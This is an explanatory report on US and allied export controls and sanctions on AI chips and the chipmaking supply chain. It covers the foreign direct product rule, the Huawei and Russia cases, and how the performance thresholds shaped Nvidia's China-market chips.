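# Export Controls and Sanctions on AI Chips and the Chip Supply Chain

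## What are export controls and sanctions on chips, and what gives them force?

Export controls on AI chips are rules that require companies to get a government's permission before selling certain processors, or the machines and memory used to make them, to certain countries or customers. An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models; Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. The United States has written most of these rules, largely since October 2022, and China is their main target. Other governments matter too, because much of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan and South Korea and the most advanced machines come from the Netherlands.

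The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes, administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. A statute authorizes the EAR, but officials can tighten, suspend or drop an individual rule within months, and they have done all three since 2022. Anyone who relies on the controls therefore has a practical reason to ask how much they depend on durable institutions and how much on a few people in office.

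### Controls on items, sanctions on names

An export control restricts an item, and whether it applies depends on what the item is, where it is going and what the buyer will do with it. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to its list of controlled goods (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). From then on, a seller needed a license, or government permission for that particular export, to ship a chip above the performance threshold to China, whether the buyer was an army laboratory or a shopping website.

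A sanction restricts dealings with a named party. On 4 April 2025, China put 11 American entities on its "unreliable entity list", barring them from new investment in China and from trade with it, whatever the goods. It has since suspended the relevant measures, most recently for two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The standard chip example is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2018 the US government forbade American companies to supply ZTE, though other Chinese companies could still buy the same ordinary chips. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes the ban as exclusion from global supply chains.

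The Entity List has features of both export controls and sanctions. It names foreign organizations that may receive US-controlled items only with a license, which BIS often refuses. Lawyers usually count it as an export control because it restricts goods rather than bank accounts, but like many sanctions, it targets named organizations. The October 2022 package combined the two approaches by adding controls on chips and widening the range of foreign-made goods that 28 Chinese organizations already on the list needed a license to receive.

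A chip designer can get around a rule about items by making a chip just under the threshold, and a listed company can get around a rule about names by setting up a new subsidiary. BIS tried to close the subsidiary loophole in September 2025 by extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but suspended the change within weeks.

### From design software to server

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, first design a chip as a digital file that lays out tens of billions of transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The engineers need software to place the transistors, wire them together and check the result. Two Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software. The third large supplier, Siemens EDA, is German-owned but began as an American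 company.

Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry uses light to print the circuit patterns on silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The finest layers require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them. Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with ASML in older types of machine.

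The foundry is most likely TSMC of Taiwan. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover contract-made chips of every sort, including simple ones for televisions and laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chips and make SMIC look closer than it is. The breakdown by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* supports this. SMIC's growth that quarter came from consumer electronics, flash memory and the supporting chips used around AI processors, while orders for AI processors helped keep TSMC's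 advanced lines full.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply data quickly enough to keep it from waiting. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix.

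China has a larger foothold in memory as a whole. Its producer CXMT had a 9% share of revenue from DRAM, the broad class of working memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10% in the second. Counterpoint expects CXMT to face further pressure as its competitors ship newer HBM, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

Packaging then joins processor and memory on a common base, with connections much denser than a circuit board allows. TSMC also leads in this step, with a process called CoWoS. Demand was so strong in October 2026 that it was looking for another partner to help with the work, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026). The last step is assembling the server. Foxconn, the largest assembler, competes with Quanta, Wistron and others, while Dell and Supermicro sell machines under their own names. A buyer turned away by one company can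 try another, so server assembly is a poor point at which to block a buyer. The more concentrated steps come earlier in the chain, and nearly all of them fall under the governments of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

### How a hub becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman explain why a concentrated industry gives power to a state by starting with the shape of networks. A network consists of nodes (a bank, a factory, an internet exchange) and the ties between them. As it grows, newcomers tend to attach themselves to nodes that already have many ties, either because a service with many users is worth more to each new user or because the busiest node has learned the most from practice. A few nodes therefore become hubs. This can happen without anyone planning it, and a single firm then finds it very hard to reverse.

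Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from the bank that became Citibank. In 1977 it served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 banks had become dependent on SWIFT, which linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

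A state with authority over a network hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. The term "weaponized interdependence" covers both. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, emphasizes bargaining, in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain an advantage over others. That description fits chip controls only partly. With its first controls, the United States aimed to deny China a capability and did not offer to lift them in return for concessions. Since late 2025, however, Washington and Beijing have both suspended measures for fixed terms during trade talks, which looks much more like bargaining.

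Farrell and Newman tested their account on finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only as an area where similar patterns seem to hold. Applying it to chips takes some care because the reasons for dependence differ. Banks stay with SWIFT largely because other banks do, so leaving requires coordination. Chip designers stay with TSMC because no other company makes their chips as well in such numbers, and a country that wants to leave must reproduce skills that took decades to build. This suggests that dependence on TSMC is harder to escape in the short run, but that a determined state could escape it without persuading other countries to do the same.

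The chip rules show both effects. The 2022 announcement set out a policy for cases in which a foreign government prevents an end-use check, a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be. After 60 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would place the company on a list of unverified parties, and after a further 60-day process it could move the company to the Entity List. The threat of a cut-off thus helps officials get information. BIS's latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes further by requiring chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to look into who owns their customers.

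### What a chokepoint needs

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that whoever governs them can cut others off. If a buyer has stock for *s* months and would need *t* months to find or build a substitute, a cut-off hurts the buyer for *t* − *s* months, or not at all if *s* is larger.

With many suppliers, *t* is close to zero. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, whose market is so diversified that it has no single point of control. The number of governments with jurisdiction over the suppliers matters more than the number of firms. Samsung's gain of 18 percentage points in HBM within a year shows that customers can switch suppliers quickly, but a buyer under an embargo gains little by switching from one Korean company to the other.

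For export controls to have force, suppliers must be few and newcomers must be unable to enter quickly. The memory market of 2026 is good evidence that entry into chipmaking is slow. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times that of a year before, a very strong incentive to produce more, yet the volume shipped grew by only about 4%. Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories to start production only in 2028. The companies building them are experienced and have access to every machine they want, so a newcomer without such access would presumably need longer.

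The government also needs jurisdiction over the suppliers. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia, Synopsys and Cadence, but ASML, TSMC and SK hynix answer to other governments. To reach them, it must either persuade those governments or rely on its foreign direct product rule, which brings goods made abroad under US control if certain US technology, software or equipment was used to make them. Farrell and Newman add that jurisdiction is of little use without an office able to exercise it. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, but the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and could use SWIFT against others only when its members agreed unanimously. For chips, the American office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), though it is less solid as an institution than it appears from outside. Its press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues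 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

The last condition is that buyers cannot stockpile enough. Unlike oil, chips are not used up when they are used, so those already in China would keep working for years after a cut-off. The buyer would lose growth, which is what AI developers want most. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train frontier systems doubles roughly every six months. If a company's purchases had to grow that fast, a stockpile equal to two years of purchases at today's rate would last a little under one year. Slower growth or better software would make it last longer. Chipmaking machines are harder to stockpile than chips in one respect, because they need spare parts and service from their maker.

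Using a chokepoint also weakens it. As long as Chinese companies can buy the best foreign chips, a domestic supplier with worse ones struggles to find customers, and so lacks the revenue and practice it needs to improve. A cut-off gives the supplier both, and makes the government willing to pay for a costly, inferior substitute as insurance. Farrell and Newman noted early on that the action against ZTE seems to have prompted a major rethink in Beijing of China's reliance on foreign chipmakers. Even the threat of a cut-off can weaken a chokepoint. Talk of cutting Russia off from SWIFT after 2014 was followed by Russian interest in alternative payment systems, though no cut-off had taken place.

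A target may want a substitute long before it has one, but the argument still implies that a government weakens a chokepoint by using it. Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger came from allies, who control key hubs themselves or could build replacements, and who might do so if they came to see American use of the network as abuse. For chips, those allies would be the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments, without which the United States controls only part of the supply chain.

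### The declared aims, and why computing power

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its October 2022 controls by stating that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. It wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make such chips. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) records that BIS linked the controlled chips to AI applications as well as to supercomputing from the start.

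US officials also stated a broader aim. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had called for the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, and BIS repeated the phrase at its briefing on the new rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). A flourishing Chinese AI industry is compatible with keeping chips out of weapons programs but not with keeping the largest possible lead, so the two aims call for different measures of success. A country-wide license requirement serves either aim, since the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system and the seller cannot tell which it will be.

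Later rules kept the security language even as the policy changed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 package as meant to close loopholes. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed to impair the capability to produce advanced chips in destinations of concern. In January 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review, which is hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead.

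The November 2026 rule tightens controls again. It lists weapons development, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation among the dangers of advanced AI, or "Super Intelligence", the term that an executive order now prescribes. It exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. In the accompanying release, BIS says it also has a commercial aim, the worldwide adoption of American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair for the period as a whole, though the trend has been very uneven.

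AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but Ansari gives the usual reason for controlling computing power, which is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings full of hardware that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas a published algorithm can't be withdrawn and a thief can copy a trained model like any other file. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count operations per second and write the number into a rule, which nobody knows how to do for the quality of an idea. BIS did try to control models directly in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a category for the weights of certain AI models, the numbers that make up a trained system. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the category.

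Ansari also describes limits to the case for computing power. Operations per second are only a proxy for what a model can do, better algorithms get more from the same hardware, and developers can spread training over several sites. A bigger difficulty is that the controls assume somebody can tell where a chip is after its sale, notice diversion (the sending on of an item to a forbidden destination or user), and stop a barred company from renting the same power over a network. A license requirement doesn't provide those abilities. Excludability is strongest at the moment of sale and weakens afterward, so the controls depend on continued checking.

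### Timeline

- **13 August 2018:** The president signs the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for BIS's main powers.
- **7 October 2022:** BIS announces country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- **17 November 2023:** Tighter rules on AI chips take effect.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system; in May it announces that it will not enforce it.
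- **30 September 2025:** BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies; in November it suspends the change for a year.
- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves certain chip sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS issues guidance that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license, as the lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report.
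- **9 November 2026:** The suspension of the affiliates rule continues to 10 January 2027 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** The rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **24 November 2026:** China extends the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

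## How can the United States block a sale between two foreign companies?

A Taiwanese foundry can sell a chip to a Chinese phone maker without any American company taking part. The US government may still require a license for the sale, because its export rules apply to goods regardless of the seller's nationality. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes US government guidance on this point: "The law follows the goods." Whether the US can block a sale therefore depends largely on whether the item is "subject to the EAR", the US export rulebook. If it is not, a foreign company can generally sell it without US permission.

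### Three routes into US jurisdiction

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out three main ways a sale between foreign companies can fall under US jurisdiction. The simplest is the item's origin. The EAR cover everything inside the United States and every American-made item anywhere in the world. An American chip in a Dubai warehouse stays under US jurisdiction no matter how many times traders resell it.

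A foreign-made product also comes under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value, which is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily embargoed ones, such as Iran and North Korea. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a part counts toward this share only if it would itself need a license, or a license exception, to go to the final destination. If a German company sells a $10 million machine containing $2 million of controlled US parts, the share is 20%. On this test, the machine can go to China without coming under the EAR, but not to Iran. BIS has set the threshold at zero for some goods. For example, certain foreign chipmaking machines bound for China come under the EAR if they contain even one listed American chip, unless an exclusion applies.

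The content test does little to restrict a chip from Taiwan, which has hardly any American parts in it. But engineers use American software to design the chip and American machines to make it. The foreign direct product rule is meant to cover chips made with these tools.

### The direct product rule, step by step

The name suggests one rule, but the regulations contained 13 versions of it in August 2026, including one for the since-abolished category of AI model weights. They share a structure, which BIS's *Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024) sets out as a table of inputs, products and destinations or users. A seller can work through it like this:

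1. **What did the maker use?** The item must be the direct product of listed technology or software under US jurisdiction, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology or software. Testing machines count as essential equipment.
2. **What is the item?** Some versions cover only certain classes of goods, such as AI chips. Others cover almost anything.
3. **Where is it going?** Depending on the version, the answer that matters may be China, Russia, Iran or anywhere in the world.
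4. **Who will receive or use it?** Some versions apply only if a particular company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user.

An item that meets all the conditions of one version is subject to the EAR, but many items subject to the EAR can be sold without a license.

A cloud company in Shenzhen might want to buy an AI chip that a Taiwanese company designs and TSMC makes. The designer almost certainly used American software, and TSMC's plant contains American machines. Either is enough for the chip to pass the first step. Its speed puts it in the class of advanced computing chips. The version for that class applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule kept this scope. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR, and the sale to Shenzhen needs a license. A sale to a Japanese company in Tokyo generally would not need a license, but a sale to the Tokyo branch of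 a Chinese company would. A sale to a Malaysian company has needed one since 19 November 2026.

A Wi-Fi chip that TSMC makes on an older production line is too simple to fall under the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, and most Chinese phone makers can buy it freely. Huawei cannot, because BIS wrote another version of the rule for Huawei.

Several of these conditions depend on what the seller knows. Avellar and Grunewald explain that warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and that a company cannot protect itself by avoiding the answers. BIS can also tell a company directly that its foreign-made goods fall under the rule. Only two officials, both at the level of deputy assistant secretary, may give or order such a notice. The notice can be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days.

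If a foreign company ignores these rules, BIS can fine it, and the Justice Department can indict its managers and seek their extradition. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that US officials can track chips far through a chain of foreign owners without help from the governments concerned, since they would need company records and perhaps inspections abroad. A small reseller may risk being caught, but a large foundry has a stronger reason to comply because BIS could cut off the American machines, spare parts and software it needs every day.

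### Huawei, 2019 to 2020

BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It added 46 more affiliates that August. According to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), one of the grounds was a federal indictment in New York that accused Huawei of breaking US law and of deceiving and obstructing investigators.

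The listing left a large gap, because TSMC could keep supplying Huawei for a year afterward without breaking US law. Huawei designed its own phone processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, and TSMC made the most advanced ones in Taiwan. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) explains that the listing reached only items subject to the EAR, most of which are in the United States or come from there. The processors had too little US content to qualify. The direct product rule of the time didn't reach them either, because it covered goods that BIS controlled for national security or military reasons, which phone processors generally were not.

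On 15 May 2020 BIS wrote a new version of the rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) gives the example of a foundry outside the United States that depends on equipment derived from US technology. If the foundry makes a chip whose design comes from Huawei's software or technology, the finished chip is subject to the EAR even if the design is not. The rule took effect the same day. BIS didn't have to give prior notice or take comments because the 2018 statute authorizing the rule exempts export rules from the usual procedure. Chips already in production could still be shipped without a license until 14 September.

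TSMC gave up Huawei, one of its largest customers, because of a US rule issued on 15 May. It said in July that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since that day and planned no shipments after 14 September.

The May rule also left a gap because it covered only chips that Huawei had helped design. Huawei could still buy a finished processor from another foreign designer, even one made in the same TSMC plant. Companies pointed this out in their comments, and some complained that the rule favored foreign suppliers over those whose comparable goods were already under US jurisdiction. BIS had also noticed efforts to use a foundry's own design rules to make Chinese chipsets outside the EAR. On 17 August 2020, BIS dropped the design condition. The rule now covered chips from any plant with US-derived equipment, "no matter from whose design", if Huawei was a party to the sale or the chip was going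 into a Huawei product. The same notice listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, many of them cloud businesses, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to 153.

An industry association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as radio and signal-conversion chips made on 28- to 130-nanometer processes. BIS refused, but it agreed to consider case by case any foreign-made item that could support only 4G or earlier networks. Items for 5G faced a presumption of denial. Qualcomm later received licenses to sell 4G processors to Huawei, and Huawei's flagship phones of 2021 lacked 5G because of the rule.

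Huawei was briefly the world's largest phone maker in 2020, but its consumer revenue fell by about half in 2021. The chip rules explain only part of that fall. New Huawei phones had already lost Google apps because of the 2019 listing, which hurt sales outside China, and in November 2020 Huawei sold its cheaper Honor brand and lost that revenue. But the controls were partly responsible for the sale too, since Huawei sold Honor largely because the brand could not get parts. Huawei returned to advanced phones in August 2023 with a processor from SMIC. The cut-off therefore delayed Huawei's advanced phones by roughly three years, less any time it covered with stockpiled chips.

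### Why not freeze Huawei's assets?

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can take the harsher step of putting a company on a list of blocked parties, usually under a 1977 emergency powers law.

| | Entity List | Treasury asset freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | BIS, after a committee of several departments votes | OFAC |
| What it forbids | Sending the company items subject to the EAR without a license | Nearly all dealings between Americans and the company |
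| Assets in the United States | Remain available to the company | Frozen |
| Buying from the company | Generally lawful | Forbidden without permission |
| Dollar payments | Generally lawful | US banks must block them |

Treasury's blocking sanctions also apply automatically to any company at least half owned by blocked parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended its own version of this rule.

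The United States has mostly used the Entity List against Chinese chip companies. The list suits its aim better than a freeze would, since it has sought to deny the companies certain inputs, not to bankrupt them. The list also does less damage at home, though it has done some. According to one trade association, as many as a quarter of rural American carriers had Huawei equipment in their networks. BIS issued a temporary license in May 2019 to keep such networks and existing phones working, and did not let it lapse until August 2020. Congress authorized $1 billion to help rural carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. A freeze would have immediately put in doubt those carriers' ordinary dealings with Huawei, along with those of banks and customers around the world.

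Treasury had a similar experience in April 2018, when it froze the assets of the Russian aluminum producer Rusal. Metal prices jumped, manufacturers in allied countries protested, and Treasury removed the company from its sanctions list the following January. Since 2021, Treasury has barred Americans from investing in the securities of the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC, but that measure does not freeze the companies' assets.

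A license requirement also lets officials tighten or loosen a restriction without lifting it, as they did with Huawei's 4G chips. The effect of a listing can therefore change depending on who decides on the licenses.

### Russia as the broadest test

The United States applied the direct product rule to all of Russia on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* counts the two versions that BIS announced that day as the fifth and sixth. The country-wide version covers foreign-made goods going to Russia or Belarus if they are in any class on the US control list, or on some further lists, and the maker used controlled US technology, software or equipment. The version for military users and their suppliers has no limit on the class of goods. For China, by contrast, BIS left most ordinary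 chips unrestricted.

The United States also had far more support for restricting chip sales to Russia than it had against Huawei. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all restricted these sales, but China and Hong Kong did not. Japan joined in March 2022, and a ministry official told Nikkei that its restrictions covered general-purpose semiconductors from the start, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan-made semiconductors skirt sanctions to enter Russia through third countries*.

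Chips reached Russia despite the export controls. Nikkei searched Russian customs records from the invasion of Ukraine to the end of 2022 and found 3,292 chip transactions worth at least $100,000 each. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023) reports that 2,358 of them, worth more than $740 million, involved American brands such as Intel and Texas Instruments, and that 1,774 of those, worth about $570 million, came through Hong Kong and mainland China. Many of the sellers were small traders, according to eeNews Europe's *Chinese firms breaking Russian embargo with US chips*. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that this trade grew tenfold from 2021 to 2022.

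The $570 million figure is widely cited, including in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), but it comes from a single count in one customs database, so the repetition doesn't make it more reliable. The count omits shipments below $100,000, so it probably understates the trade, though it also relies on importers to label brands correctly. A companion search for Japanese brands, with a lower cut-off of $50,000, found 89 transactions worth about $11 million up to March 2023. More than 70% of those shipments came from China and Hong Kong, followed by South Korea, a member of the coalition.

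C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, estimated that microelectronics shipments from Hong Kong to Russia were worth about $528 million in the first half of 2023. That figure covers European as well as American makers, so it is not directly comparable with Nikkei's, but it does not suggest that the trade through Hong Kong was fading.

The evidence conflicts on the total volume of shipments to Russia. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* compares two sets of records for the most tightly controlled items. United Nations trade data, which rely on exporting countries' reports, show that shipments in 2022 and 2023 stayed at between a third and a half of their level before the invasion. Russian customs data show a clear rise after March 2022, mostly from Hong Kong and China. The Russian data are probably more accurate about what arrived, because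 a trader evading an embargo has good reason to hide the destination when the goods leave but less reason to hide the goods from Russian customs.

Even so, a rise in the dollar value of imports does not necessarily mean more chips, because middlemen charge for the risk and the extra journey. If they doubled the price, $570 million would buy only as many chips as $285 million did before the war. Russia may well have received fewer chips than the customs values suggest, but the embargo did not stop the supply.

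Ordinary chips are hard to embargo because they are small and cheap, distributors everywhere stock them, and a weapons factory can make do with modest numbers. AI chips come from fewer makers and their users need them in bulk, which should make diversion easier to notice. But AI chips worth as much as the chips that slipped through to Russia would matter a great deal. At the $40,000 a chip that CNAS assumed in 2023, $570 million would have bought about 14,000 of them. CNAS estimated that a laboratory training a frontier model at the time needed thousands or tens of thousands.

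### The cost to allies and to American suppliers

Foreign governments have objected for decades to the United States regulating sales between foreign companies. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honor the contracts, and the administration gave way within months. Under the chip rules, the United States claims similar authority over what a Taiwanese or Dutch company may sell from its own factory.

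Another objection is commercial. A manufacturer that fears a future American ban has a reason to buy parts elsewhere, and each one that does so leaves American suppliers with less revenue and Washington with less leverage. Cleary Trade Watch mentioned the competitiveness of American chipmaking equipment and software when the Huawei rule was days old.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it makes switching parts much less useful. Under a pure content test, a toolmaker could escape the controls by replacing an American chip with a Taiwanese one. That no longer works for much of the equipment covered by BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A machine bound for China can now fall under the EAR because it contains a chip from a plant with US-derived equipment, and nearly every modern chip plant has some. To avoid the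 rule, a company must therefore find factories that use no American machines or design software. This argument is strong in the short run but weaker over a decade or more, since China could build such factories and sell their output to anyone else who dislikes the American rules.

The United States has made some concessions to allies. BIS waives its zero threshold for certain lithography machines if the country they come from controls them itself, and it exempted coalition members with similar controls from the license requirements of its direct product rules for Russia. Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines have allowed similar exemptions. If an allied government adopts roughly the controls the United States wants, these arrangements let it apply its own law to its own companies, which removes much of the offense.

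The Bureau of Industry and Security is blunter in its November 2026 rule, where it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system. The rule makes no exception for allies.

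## Which AI chips may be sold to China, and how has the line moved?

Nearly every advanced AI chip is subject to the EAR by one of the routes just described, so the chips a Chinese data center can buy depend on the performance limits in the US rules and on how officials treat license applications. The rules BIS wrote between October 2023 and January 2026 divide chips into three bands. Chips in the slowest band generally need no license. Faster chips, up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which came out in late 2024, need a license that BIS considers case by case. BIS presumes that it will refuse a license for anything faster than that. Nvidia has done much to shape these limits, first by designing chips to fit under them and later by lobbying the president to raise them.

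### Speed and connections, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met both of two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. Its connections to other chips, excluding memory, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

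An AI chip can process short numbers quickly or long ones more slowly, and multiplying by the bit length puts both on the same scale. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is a good example. Its data sheet from Nvidia (2021) gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 was 4% over the limit on processing speed, and its connections ran at exactly the other limit, 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both limits with this chip in mind.

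BIS considered the speed of a chip's connections to other chips because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The chips exchange partial results during training, and slow connections leave them idle until the data arrives. BIS therefore treated a chip with slow connections as safe to sell, however fast it could calculate.

Nvidia made the A800 by keeping the A100's processor and slowing its connections. Euronews (2022) reported that the A800 carried 400 gigabytes a second between chips. An ordinary link to the rest of the computer adds 64, for a total of 464, which is still under the limit. To prevent a simpler workaround, BIS had also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed, but Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. The chip was in production by the third quarter of 2022. Nvidia had some warning in late August, when US officials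 privately told it to stop selling the A100 and the coming H100 to China without a license.

The H100 is much faster. Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure includes the gain from "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros. The rules exclude that gain, so the figure is halved and then multiplied by 16, which gives 15,832, more than three times the limit. For China, Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with its connections slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second but with the same speed in AI work.

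Chinese companies could buy the H800 for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 it was clear they were training AI on it without significant problems. Slow connections delay training much less when engineers write software that makes chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate.

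### Performance density, 2023

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) measures speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because each step is two operations. Data sheets usually count both operations already, so TPP is the data-sheet figure times the bit length, and the A100 still comes to 4,992. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. The old text left unclear which length counts, and the new text specifies the length of the numbers being multiplied.

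BIS added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. If the rule limited only speed, a buyer could order several small, efficient chips instead of one large one. Under the density limit, a chip of moderate speed avoids the license requirement only if its die is large for that speed, which makes it expensive to manufacture. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts toward the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

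For data-center chips, the two measures combine like this:

| TPP | Performance density at which China sales need a license |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | None |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Any |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, was above that limit, and Nvidia soon released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. BIS also created an exception for gaming chips above the limit and for the less dense data-center chips. Sellers using it must notify BIS before shipping to China, which gives officials a chance to object.

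The new test immediately covered the A800 and H800. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists both among the products that Nvidia could no longer sell to Chinese companies without a license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the test also covered many chips that aren't needed to train frontier models.

Within weeks Nvidia had three more chips ready for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on speed and density. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with part of it disabled. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

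148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

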